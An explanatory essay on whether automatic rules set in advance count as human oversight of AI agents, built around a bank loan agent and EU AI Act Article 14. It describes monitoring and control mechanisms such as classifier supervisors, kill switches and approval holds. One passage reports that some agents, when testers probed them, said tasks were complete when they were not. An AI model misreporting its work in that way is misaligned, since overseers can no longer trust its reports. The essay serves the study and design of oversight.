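# Whether Automatic Rules Set in Advance Count as Human Oversight of AI

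## What is a pre-set rule, and how does it differ from a person who can step in?

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), in the broad sense, means that at least one person supervises an AI system and typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Several laws now require some form of this oversight. The most specific is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires that natural persons (human beings, not companies) can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. "High-risk" is the Act's label for the categories of system on which it places its main duties. From here on, "human oversight" means the Article 14 requirement.

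A pre-set rule is an instruction that someone sets before an AI system acts and that automatically triggers an intervention when a condition is met. Examples include a spending cap and a list of files that a program may never delete. Organisations use such rules because AI systems work faster and in greater volume than people can follow. They may want to count these rules as their human oversight, but researchers disagree about whether the rules qualify.

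### A bank, an AI agent and three rules

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide 200 consumer loan applications an hour. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as calling software tools, rather than only answering. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the agent runs, so two runs on the same task may differ. The loan agent might fetch an applicant's payroll records, look up her existing debts, work out a monthly instalment and send her a letter. For the next applicant, it might do these things in another order or look something up twice.

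A software company built the agent and sold it to the bank. In the AI Act's vocabulary the software company is the provider, the party that develops a system and places it on the market. The bank is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. Either could build pre-set rules into the system. Here the bank's staff wrote all three:

- Rule 1 rejects any application whose stated income does not match payroll records.
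- Rule 2 halts the agent if the refusal rate over the last 200 cases passes a limit.
- Rule 3 holds every loan above €25,000 for a loan officer.

The loan officer also has a manual stop control, which halts the agent whenever she chooses to use it.

Rule 1 is a block, a pre-set rule that prevents or rejects one action or case with no person involved at that moment. Rule 2 is an automatic stop, which halts the whole system when a measured quantity passes a limit. At 200 cases an hour, the last 200 cases cover one hour of work, so Rule 2 responds to the overall pattern of decisions and cannot detect whether any single refusal was right. Companies already put automatic stops on AI agents. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes triggers that halt an agent without human intervention, based on its request rate or its spending on tokens (the units of text by which AI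 companies bill). Rule 3 is a hold, which pauses an action until a person decides on it.

| Control | What sets it off | Who or what acts at that moment | Who acted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (block) | Stated income and payroll records differ | Software alone | Staff who decided that a mismatch means refusal |
| Rule 2 (automatic stop) | The refusal rate over 200 cases passes the limit | Software alone | Staff who chose the measure and the limit |
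| Rule 3 (hold) | The loan is above €25,000 | Software pauses the case, then the loan officer decides it | Staff who chose the amount |
| Manual stop | The officer thinks something is wrong | The loan officer | Whoever built the control; nobody had to name a condition |

The hold is the mixed case. Software picks out the loan, but the loan cannot take effect without the officer, which is why engineers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop. A pause counts as a hold here only if a person must approve the action before it goes ahead. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes a run that pauses before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, so that "a person or policy" can approve or reject it. If a policy decides, the pause is not a hold. If a €30,000 loan went ahead because the officer had not answered within an hour, she would have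 had only a chance to veto it. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to make the system refuse the action when a review times out.

When a loan is held, the officer also has an override, which is the power to reverse or disregard the output of the AI system or a pre-set rule. For example, she can refuse a loan that the agent recommended approving. She can override Rule 1's rejections only if the bank separately gives her that power.

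With the manual stop, the agent acts by default and a person outside the process can interrupt it (engineers call this human-on-the-loop). She may press the stop button because the refusal letters read oddly or because three customers complained, and nobody had to think of either reason in advance. But she needs time to act. The intervention window is the time between when a person could notice a problem and when the action takes effect. If the agent sends each refusal as soon as it decides, that window is almost zero, and the button protects only later applicants. How many it protects depends on how fast it works, which many organisations do not know. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, found in a poll that 56 percent of respondents could not say how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32 percent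 believed they could do it within 60 minutes, the time it takes the loan agent to decide 200 applications.

### Fixed conditions, and the judgement of a second model

All three of the bank's rules depend on fixed conditions: a match between two records, a rate, and an amount. Anyone who knows the rule and the facts of the case can work out what will happen. In Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* (2025), Royal Hansen, Google's vice-president for security engineering, compares hard limits on agents to the limits people set on their credit cards, which block transactions above a certain value or volume.

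Another fixed condition is a permission list, such as the one Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its agent for writing software. A "deny" rule blocks the agent from using a named tool or command, an "ask" rule holds the action until the user confirms it, and an "allow" rule lets the action through. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

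The program enforces these rules itself, so they do not depend on the language model following them. This separates a pre-set rule from an instruction in the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The bank could write in the prompt that the agent must never approve a loan without checking payroll records. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction makes a violation less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it approves the loan anyway.

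The other kind of trigger is the judgement of a second AI model. In a small example from OpenAI, a customer writes to a support agent. Before that agent starts, a second one judges whether the customer is asking for help with maths homework, and if so, the program blocks the request. The developer has fixed the question, the model that answers it and the consequence of a yes, but not the answer in any particular case. At the bank, a rule of this kind might have a second model read every draft refusal and block those whose reasons do not fit the applicant's file, though nobody there could say beforehand exactly which refusals it would block.

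In August 2026, Anthropic made a mode of this kind the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier (a model that sorts what it reads into categories) checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Fixed conditions also apply before and after this check. The user's deny and ask rules apply first, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user.

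A second model can react to a case that nobody listed, and in that respect it is closer to a human reviewer than Rule 1 is. The panel on which Hansen spoke suggested using other AIs as supervisors for this purpose, since people cannot watch every move an agent makes. But the supervisor is also an AI system, so the bank has to ask, as it did about the first system, who could notice when it goes wrong.

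### Why organisations want such rules

Suppose the bank dropped its rules and had loan officers review every decision. At six minutes a case, the 200 cases the agent handles each hour would take 20 hours to review. The bank would need 20 officers working without breaks, which would probably defeat the purpose of buying the agent. A single officer reviewing every application would have 18 seconds for each. At six minutes each, she can review ten an hour, so Rule 3 is workable with one officer only if no more than 5 percent of applications are for loans above €25,000.

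The workload is even larger if someone has to approve each step the agent takes and not just each loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every action impossible by construction for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. It recommends layers of oversight, in which people approve individual cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable groups, and elsewhere monitor for exceptions or review overall performance. Rule 3 is a layer of the first kind. Kaptein and colleagues make a similar point about companies with many agents, which generate more requests for approval than their staff can meaningfully review. Practitioners have raised the problem too. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) questions human approval as a standard safeguard for enterprises that will soon run thousands of agents.

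Some interventions also have to happen faster than a person can act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which nobody can correct in the moment, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

A person who can step in may also pay too little attention because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. An officer who has seen the agent get 300 large loans right may not read the next one very closely, and her approval will look the same as all her others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The figure alone isn't enough to establish that, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands, as Anthropic concedes, and a careful reader would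 approve those too. Anthropic also published the figure while arguing for its automatic alternative. Still, a person who approves 97 of every 100 prompts gets very little practice at refusing.

### The dispute

One can think Rule 1 sensible and still doubt that it is human oversight.

On one view, a person exercises her judgement when she writes the rule. A credit manager at the bank has weighed the loans that would go bad if applicants overstated their income against the honest customers whom the bank would turn away, and has decided that a mismatch means refusal. Software then applies her decision 200 times an hour, in the same way all day. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue for a demanding version of this view. They say that intervening in an agent's individual actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that intervening on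 overall patterns comes too late for harms that become visible only afterwards. People therefore have to exercise control before and after the agent acts. Under what the paper calls anticipatory oversight, a person first sets the rules, the values and the conditions on which the agent must hand a case over. After the agent has acted, the person inspects what it did and revises the rules for the next round.

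That is much more than writing Rule 1 and having no further involvement. Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design, not human correction. Baum and colleagues also present anticipatory oversight as an addition to intervention during operation. Their hand-over conditions serve the same purpose as Rule 3, and a bank with only Rule 1 could not claim their support.

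On the other view, oversight means that someone can judge cases the rule's author did not foresee. Suppose an applicant changed jobs three weeks ago, so her form gives her new salary while the payroll records still give the old one. Nobody has lied, but Rule 1, which the credit manager wrote with dishonest applicants in mind, rejects her. A loan officer who read the file would probably spot the explanation quickly, but under Rule 1 no loan officer sees the file.

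Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure beforehand, and people therefore have to assess what an agent does while it is doing it. Their argument is about testing before release, but it applies just as well to rules written before release. Kaptein and colleagues propose a system of automatic policies, but they grant that a person who sees everything an agent has done so far can exercise judgement that no such policy can replicate. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), "human oversight" usually refers to personnel who oversee an AI system while it operates.

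The applicant with the new job is a problem for the first view. The credit manager may well notice a cluster of such refusals at the end of the month and rewrite Rule 1, but by then the bank has turned this applicant away. Supporters of the second view have to explain who will check the other 199 applications of that hour, and how alert that person will be. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe "approval fatigue", in which people who answer an agent's repeated requests stop paying close attention. They propose building deliberate points of friction into the software, rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue. A bank that did this would lose some of the speed for which it bought the agent.

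## Can setting a rule in advance be a form of human oversight?

When Rule 1 rejects the applicant with the new job, the credit manager who wrote the rule is busy with something else. Whether she is still overseeing the agent depends on what a person has to do to count as an overseer. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have recently given fairly precise answers. Those who write directly about oversight accept that setting limits in advance can be part of it, provided that someone keeps checking the limits' effects and can change them.

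### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the engineers' terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" precisely, by what would happen without the person. A person is in the loop if a decision process, such as the agent's handling of an application, cannot produce an effective output without her. She is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but she could prevent, change or override one, or stop the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

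This distinction doesn't depend on how much work the person does. On the scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), the computer acts at level 5 only if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto before it acts. Level 6 is one step further towards machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider the change one of kind, because the computer now acts if she does nothing.

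The answer also depends on which process we consider. Rule 3 makes the loan officer a gate for loans above €25,000. She is not a gate for the agent's work as a whole, because smaller loans go out without her, but she is a switch because she can stop it manually.

Rules 1 and 2 are harder to classify because the definitions apply only to people, so a rule cannot be in the loop or on it. Baum and Laux define the default process as whatever happens when nobody outside it intervenes. Rule 1 rejects applications when nobody intervenes, so the rule is part of the process that someone has to oversee. The same is true of Rule 2, although if the agent stays off until a person restarts it, that person is a gate for the restart.

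No application waits for the credit manager, so she is not a gate. She may be a switch, depending on when she can correct the process.

### Correcting a process before it runs

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of correction by when they happen. In the synchronous mode, a person watches the system and can step in before an output takes effect. An officer's control would be synchronous even if the bank held back a day's refusals until she had looked through them. In the asynchronous mode, she reviews logs daily or weekly and changes the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting a parameter. In the anticipatory mode, she sets constraints or limits of authority before the system operates.

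A self-driving car's emergency brake shows why Baum and Laux include the anticipatory mode, since the brake acts too fast for a person to correct it while it is acting. They count a person as on the loop if she can adjust the brake's settings, perhaps within a range set by law.

Rule 1 resembles the brake only up to a point. A brake would be useless if it had to wait for a person, but the bank chose to send its refusal letters at once and could hold every mismatch for a day without defeating the purpose of the check. The brake example therefore supports rules whose purpose depends on speed much more than it supports rules that merely save staff time.

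The anticipatory mode is also limited because, of the three modes, only synchronous correction can change an individual outcome. A person who reviews logs or sets limits changes the process for later cases, but the case that exposed the fault has already been decided. If the credit manager revises Rule 1, an applicant it has already rejected stays rejected unless the bank provides a separate way to reverse the refusal.

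Every design decision constrains what a system later does, so Baum and Laux need a way to keep the anticipatory mode from swallowing the whole of engineering. They require three things together:

- The person acts on a live process, at some point between the system's first deployment and its retirement.
- She has a specific deployment in view, and not the system's behaviour in general.
- She can inspect how the system behaves and revise the constraints.

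They regard revisability as the most important requirement, so they classify a choice that nobody can revisit as design. The credit manager meets all three requirements if she chose the payroll check for this bank's customers and can change it later. Suppose instead that the software company had built the same check into every copy it sold, with no setting to change it. The applicant would get the same letter, but nobody at the bank would be exercising anticipatory control.

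In practice, the anticipatory and asynchronous modes overlap. A manager who reads a month of refusals and then rewrites Rule 1 has reviewed past decisions and set a limit on future ones. Baum and Laux separate the modes by whether the person is asking if a past decision was acceptable or if the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. A careful manager would ask both questions. The label matters little as long as the bank does not treat "anticipatory" as permission to skip reviewing past decisions.

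### Is the rule's author an overseer?

A person can be on the loop and still oversee the system badly. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. Each instance of the anticipatory mode has to meet this definition individually, since Baum and Laux do not declare that the mode as a whole does.

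The credit manager can easily be prepared, since she may know more about lending than any of her colleagues, but it is less clear that she monitors. Baum and Laux say that nobody monitors in the anticipatory mode while the deployer runs the system, so she is not an overseer on a strict reading. On a looser reading, reviewing the logs counts as monitoring operations. The looser reading seems better because Baum and Laux hold that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision, and because the strict reading would also exclude anyone who audits the system weekly.

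Even so, the reduction in risk has to be substantial, and a revision protects only later applicants. Monthly revisions could prevent most of Rule 1's mistakes if they are frequent, modest and reversible, but revising the rule afterwards is little use if a single unforeseen action could do irreparable harm. Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". A manager who wrote Rule 1 and never looked at it again clearly fails the definition, while one who reads a sample of refusals every week and has the authority to suspend the rule or the agent arguably meets it. Whether her oversight satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act is a separate, legal question.

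According to Baum and Laux, a required approval, such as the hold in Rule 3, is not in itself oversight. In their account, an overseer corrects a process from outside, while a person whose approval the process needs is part of it. By this definition, the hold is a weaker claim to human oversight than it looks, even though no large loan takes effect without the officer. If the officer clicks "approve" on every held loan without reading it, nobody has overseen those loans. A trained colleague with only a stop button might protect applicants better than that officer does.

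The careless officer shows that approval is not enough for oversight. Baum and Laux go further and claim that being a necessary part of a process never counts as overseeing it, because they treat the overseer's role as external. But suppose the officer reads each held file closely and refuses the bad loans. By ordinary standards, she is monitoring the agent and intervening to reduce risk. Baum and Laux can reply that she then has two roles, which they allow, though they warn that the roles conflict because someone who has to keep loans moving loses some of her critical distance from the agent that proposes them. They suggest having an independent person review overall patterns and designing software that shows the officer where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark. Whether we say she has one role or two, Rule 3 gives her the opportunity to oversee the agent, but a count of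 her approvals can't show whether she did so.

### Reasons instead of a list of rules

Baum and colleagues describe in much more detail what a person has to set in advance. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent answers her mail and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, though, it mainly turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares about mentoring and would be dismayed, but she would probably have approved each refusal on its own, and by the time the pattern is visible, the students have already gone without their meetings.

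Baum and colleagues divide their cycle of setting limits, inspecting and revising into specification, runtime and inspection phases. They call what the professor writes in the specification phase a normative agenda. It includes her values, the purposes of the agent's work, the limits of its authority and the triggers for handing a case back to her. During inspection she may discover commitments she had never written down, such as giving students priority, and she adds them for the next round.

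The scheme draws a good deal on Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who divided supervising a machine into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Baum and colleagues shift much of the supervisor's effort from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand, and to learning afterwards.

They would call Rule 1 a limit of authority and Rule 3 a hand-over trigger. Rule 2 can also be a trigger if its halt calls someone in, since they list signs of drift over many actions among the reasons to involve a person. This is why they describe anticipatory oversight as a complement to reactive oversight, in which people respond to what an agent does. The agenda determines when a person must step in, and that person then decides what the agenda's author could not settle beforehand. If the bank dismissed its loan officers because it now had an agenda, no one would be there to take over when a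 hand-over trigger was met.

Baum and colleagues also make three demands on the technology:

- **Articulability:** the system can hold the agenda as reasons, which other reasons may outweigh or cancel.
- **Inspectability:** a person can read the agent's actions against the agenda, including patterns over many actions, in an amount that she can cope with. A million machine-readable justifications would not do.
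- **Modifiability:** her revisions reach the agent reliably and soon enough to matter, without a full retraining each time.

Rule 1 does badly on articulability. The credit manager's reason for it was that a mismatch suggests an applicant has overstated her income. That reason loses its force when the applicant has just changed jobs, but the rule contains only the mismatch, so the software applies it anyway. For Baum and colleagues, a mechanism that reduces reasons to a closed list of rules fails even if it decides every case correctly. The bank could add an exception for new jobs, then others for parental leave and for people with two employers. Baum and colleagues assume that such a list can never be complete, because the same fact can support a refusal in one file and count against it in the next, but they present this as a working assumption that experience might overturn. It might well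 be wrong for payroll checks. Perhaps a mismatch has only a dozen innocent explanations, and listing them would work nearly as well as weighing reasons.

The block meets the other two demands, that people can inspect it and modify it, better than most of the system around it. A log of the two income figures shows why it rejected someone, and one edit changes how it treats the next application. A trained model that weighs reasons would probably be harder to inspect and modify.

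Baum and colleagues doubt that present agents meet these demands in any serious sense. They cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues describe eleven ways agents failed when testers probed them in live use. Some agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed it was not, which would have misled an overseer who relied on those reports.

They conclude that if high-risk agents cannot have effective oversight without the anticipatory mode, and the technology cannot meet the demands, organisations should defer deployment rather than weaken the demands. They leave open whether going ahead would also breach Article 14. A company that used this theory to defend its automatic rules might find that the theory instead supports delaying the agent's deployment.

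The account also presents an obstacle for the bank because it covers a single person who supervises one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs more work before it applies to institutions that supervise. The bank would have to make a particular person the supervisor, and a credit manager who needs a committee's consent to change Rule 1 only partly fits that role.

### Control from a distance

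An older theory of meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, underlies this account. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sought to give the phrase a philosophical basis. They argue that being present is not enough for control, since a person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also argue that the person in control need not be close by in time or space, which makes their theory easier to reconcile with rules set in advance than most. The theory sets two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

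A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Rule 1 has the same weakness, because the software responds to a mismatch, which often accompanies a false statement, rather than to whether the statement is false.

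Tracking differs from the causal position that interests Baum and Laux. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the theory bases control mainly on whether a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, and less on a causal link between them. The credit manager's rule can therefore decide every mismatch at the bank and still fail to track her reasons.

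Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that tracking requires the system to identify all the relevant reasons in a situation, weigh them against one another and act accordingly. No block with a fixed condition can do that. But Kozlovski also explains that "system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around the machine. The block need not track every reason by itself if the bank as a whole does, for example because a complaints desk reopens wrong refusals.

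The block might also count as human oversight if the bank restricts where it applies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car which cannot deal safely with cyclists may remain under meaningful control if it has its own lanes. Similarly, the bank could apply Rule 1 only to people who have had the same employer for a year, for whom a mismatch is better evidence of a false statement. The case for a block is probably strongest when its condition is so narrow that its author's reason nearly always applies when the condition is met.

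Even a perfect tracker would leave some choices to people. Kozlovski's main argument is that weighing reasons does not always favour a single option. There may be no uniquely right number of honest applicants to turn away for each bad loan avoided, but whoever writes Rule 1 still has to pick one.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Her understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Similarly, the credit manager's absence when Rule 1 rejects someone does not excuse her. Baum and colleagues go further and hold that she owes affected people an explanation even if she made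 no mistake, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

Tracing fails when one person has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen at the bank. If the software company knows that payroll records lag by a month but the credit manager, who answers for Rule 1, does not, neither satisfies the condition.

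Rule 1 could meet both conditions and still be a bad rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, for example, that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. The conditions are also not generally accepted. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the concept in medicine, found that 17 of the works it covered included tracing and 12 included tracking, but it found no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

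### Four conditions on the person

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They say an overseer can influence a system by adjusting its parameters, so the credit manager may be overseeing the agent when she changes how large a mismatch Rule 1 tolerates. However, they exclude engineering decisions and do not say exactly how to distinguish these from parameter adjustments.

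They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A block has effects but no knowledge or intentions, so the conditions have to apply to a person. The table compares the credit manager, who acts through Rule 1, with the loan officer at the manual stop.

| Condition | What it requires | Credit manager, through Rule 1 | Loan officer, at the manual stop |
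|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | Reaches every future case, but no letter already sent | Reaches later cases, and the present one only if there is time |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Knows the usual pattern, but not the applicant | Can open a file, but has 18 seconds for each if she reads them all |
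| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Can decide at leisure | Has to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, with due regard for everyone affected | Had the bank's losses in mind | May have a lending target |

The credit manager may have less causal power than it seems. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A manager whose requests to change Rule 1 wait in a queue for six months has something close to a pseudo-option.

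The strongest argument for setting a rule in advance is that it demands less self-control from the overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and finds the work so dull that her mind inevitably wanders. Someone who writes a rule needs to concentrate only for the afternoon it takes to write it.

How much she can know in advance depends on the rule. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose. She usually has enough when she sets a spending cap, because the bank doesn't want the agent to exceed it for any reason. But she doesn't have enough when she writes Rule 1, because the right answer depends on why the figures differ, and she can't know that until someone applies.

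Organisations are most likely to overlook the condition of fitting intentions. Rule 1 protects the bank from bad loans, while human oversight under the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The credit manager could make the rule stricter and report fewer losses while refusing more honest people. Sterz and colleagues discuss a personnel manager with a similar conflict, who has to correct unfairness in a hiring system but also invite only the strongest candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that more motivating work could make the right intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop someone who has bad ones.

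Effectiveness in this sense is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues admit that their account is less helpful for deciding whether something is human oversight at all. We can use it to judge whether a credit manager who reviews her rule is a weak or strong overseer, but it doesn't make a rule that nobody reviews count as oversight.

### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that anticipatory oversight produces documents, which can give an impression of human control where there is none. A bank could write an impressive agenda, hold an inspection meeting every month, file the minutes and change nothing. Baum and colleagues point out that having a person in the loop carries the same danger, since her presence can lend legitimacy to decisions she did not really control. The objection is therefore not a reason to prefer having an officer approve everything.

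Baum and colleagues reply by pointing to three features of their account. An agenda that sets out reasons looks different from a flat list written for a regulator. Inspectors must compare series of actions with that agenda, which is more than keeping records. And the person in charge has to answer for harm whether or not she followed the procedure. Baum and colleagues claim only that these features make the illusion possible to identify, not that they prevent it.

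The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves out who would do the identifying. The bank holds the agenda and the logs, and a bank that only wants to appear to exercise oversight has little reason to examine them. A consultant could write an agenda of well-ordered reasons that no one at the bank ever reads. The duty to answer has force only if somebody demands an answer, and the applicant with the new job may not know that a rule rejected her. Baum and colleagues grant that affected people need a recognised right to challenge what an agent did and the resources to exercise it, and that their framework secures neither.

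## Does a pre-set rule satisfy the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement?

A pre-set rule does not satisfy Article 14 by itself. The article lists what people must be able to do while a high-risk system is in use, and a rule can only assist them. Lawyers and officials disagree about how much of the oversight a rule may take over, especially about whether a person must be able to intervene in every case before the decision takes effect.

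### Is the loan agent covered, and from when?

The bank's agent is probably a high-risk system. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Adding a loan officer would not change this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The Commission would also assess linked systems as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the agent into a payroll checker, a calculator and a letter-writer would not avoid the high-risk classification.

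A bank that used only Rule 1, which compares two numbers, would probably have no AI system to oversee. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that the Act covers an automated decision-making system only if it infers from its input how to generate an output.

The duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged. Because Article 14 does not yet apply, no court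 can have found a company in breach of it, and the interpretations so far come from officials, lawyers and scholars.

### What the article requires

Paragraph 1 of the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A credit manager who wrote Rule 1 before the agent went live and never came back to it did nothing to oversee the agent during that period. But if she reads a sample of refusals every Friday and can change the rule, she is doing something to oversee the agent while it is in use, even though she isn't there when Rule 1 rejects a particular applicant.

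Paragraph 1 also concerns what people can do, not what they actually do. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Bauer runs a compliance firm and offers this reading as a step toward an economic model of contract penalties, so it carries little authority, but the Article's wording supports it. He also acknowledges a drawback of this reading. A regulator can check whether the bank appointed and trained someone, but neither fact shows that the person could overturn a decision in practice.

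Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Rules 1 and 3 do not fit this purpose well, because Rule 1 exists to protect the bank and Rule 3's €25,000 limit is based on what the bank stands to lose. An applicant who needs €3,000 to repair the car she drives to work may suffer more from a wrong refusal than one who wanted €40,000 for a kitchen, yet only the second applicant's case goes to a loan officer. Rule 2 fits the purpose better, since a sudden rise in refusals could well mean that the agent is treating applicants wrongly.

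Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Presumably more autonomy calls for more oversight, so a company can't justify less oversight simply by arguing that its agent works too fast for people to follow. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

In both cases, the provider has to identify the measure before the sale. The bank's own staff invented Rules 1, 2 and 3, so on a strict reading none of them is an Article 14 measure. But if the software company had instructed every customer to set a limit on the refusal rate and let them choose the number, Rule 2 would be the bank's way of carrying out the provider's measure. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise how they do that.

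A deployer that does much more than fill in a number also risks becoming the system's provider, with all the duties that follow. Under Article 25, this can happen when a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing the values and limits an agent works by would count as such a modification. Three simple rules seem unlikely to count, but a bank that wrote the agent a long normative agenda should probably ask a lawyer first.

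Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. The deployer must hold any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

### The three rules against the five abilities

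Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table covers each of the bank's rules on its own, without the manual stop or any other control.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Rule 1 (block) | Rule 2 (automatic stop) | Rule 3 (hold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Produces a list of refusals that somebody could study | Detects anomalies that change the refusal rate, and helps a person only if the halt alerts her | Shows the officer large loans and no others |
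| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | No help | No help, and staff may take the absence of a halt as proof that all is well | No help, and it puts the officer in the position where she most needs this awareness |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | No help | No help | Gives her the occasion, if the file explains the agent's recommendation |
| (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Fails, unless somebody can reopen refusals | Fails, because it reacts to a total | Meets it for loans above €25,000 only |
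| (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely | Fails, because no person chooses to intervene | Halts the agent, but not at a person's wish | Lets her refuse one loan, but not stop the agent |

Every ability in the left-hand column is something a person has. This matters most for Rule 2, the automatic stop. Ability (e) requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure". A bank might argue that an automatic stop is a similar procedure, but the officer can't use Rule 2 to interrupt the agent. If the letters become abusive while the refusal rate stays below the limit, Rule 2 does nothing, and she needs a way to halt the agent herself.

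None of the rules helps with ability (b), staying aware of automation bias. People can trust the whole arrangement too much even under Rule 1, although a bank might argue that automation bias cannot arise there because nobody is reviewing anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that both deployers and the people affected may wrongly assume that a system always performs reliably and that human operators will catch anything unusual.

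In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode for testing people who do review cases. The system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, and the deployer watches whether its staff notice. The bank could give its loan officer a test file in which the agent recommends a loan that the applicant plainly can't repay. AESIA wants to confine this to testing because deliberate errors in live operation could lead to real mistakes.

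### "In any particular situation"

Ability (d) is the hardest for a general rule to provide. A rule covers kinds of situations, but the person overseeing the system must be able to decide about each particular case. Rule 1 treats the applicant with the new job the same as someone who invented a salary. The bank could solve this by letting a loan officer reopen Rule 1's refusals, but then the officer's power to do so would satisfy the requirement, and Rule 1 would be part of what she oversees.

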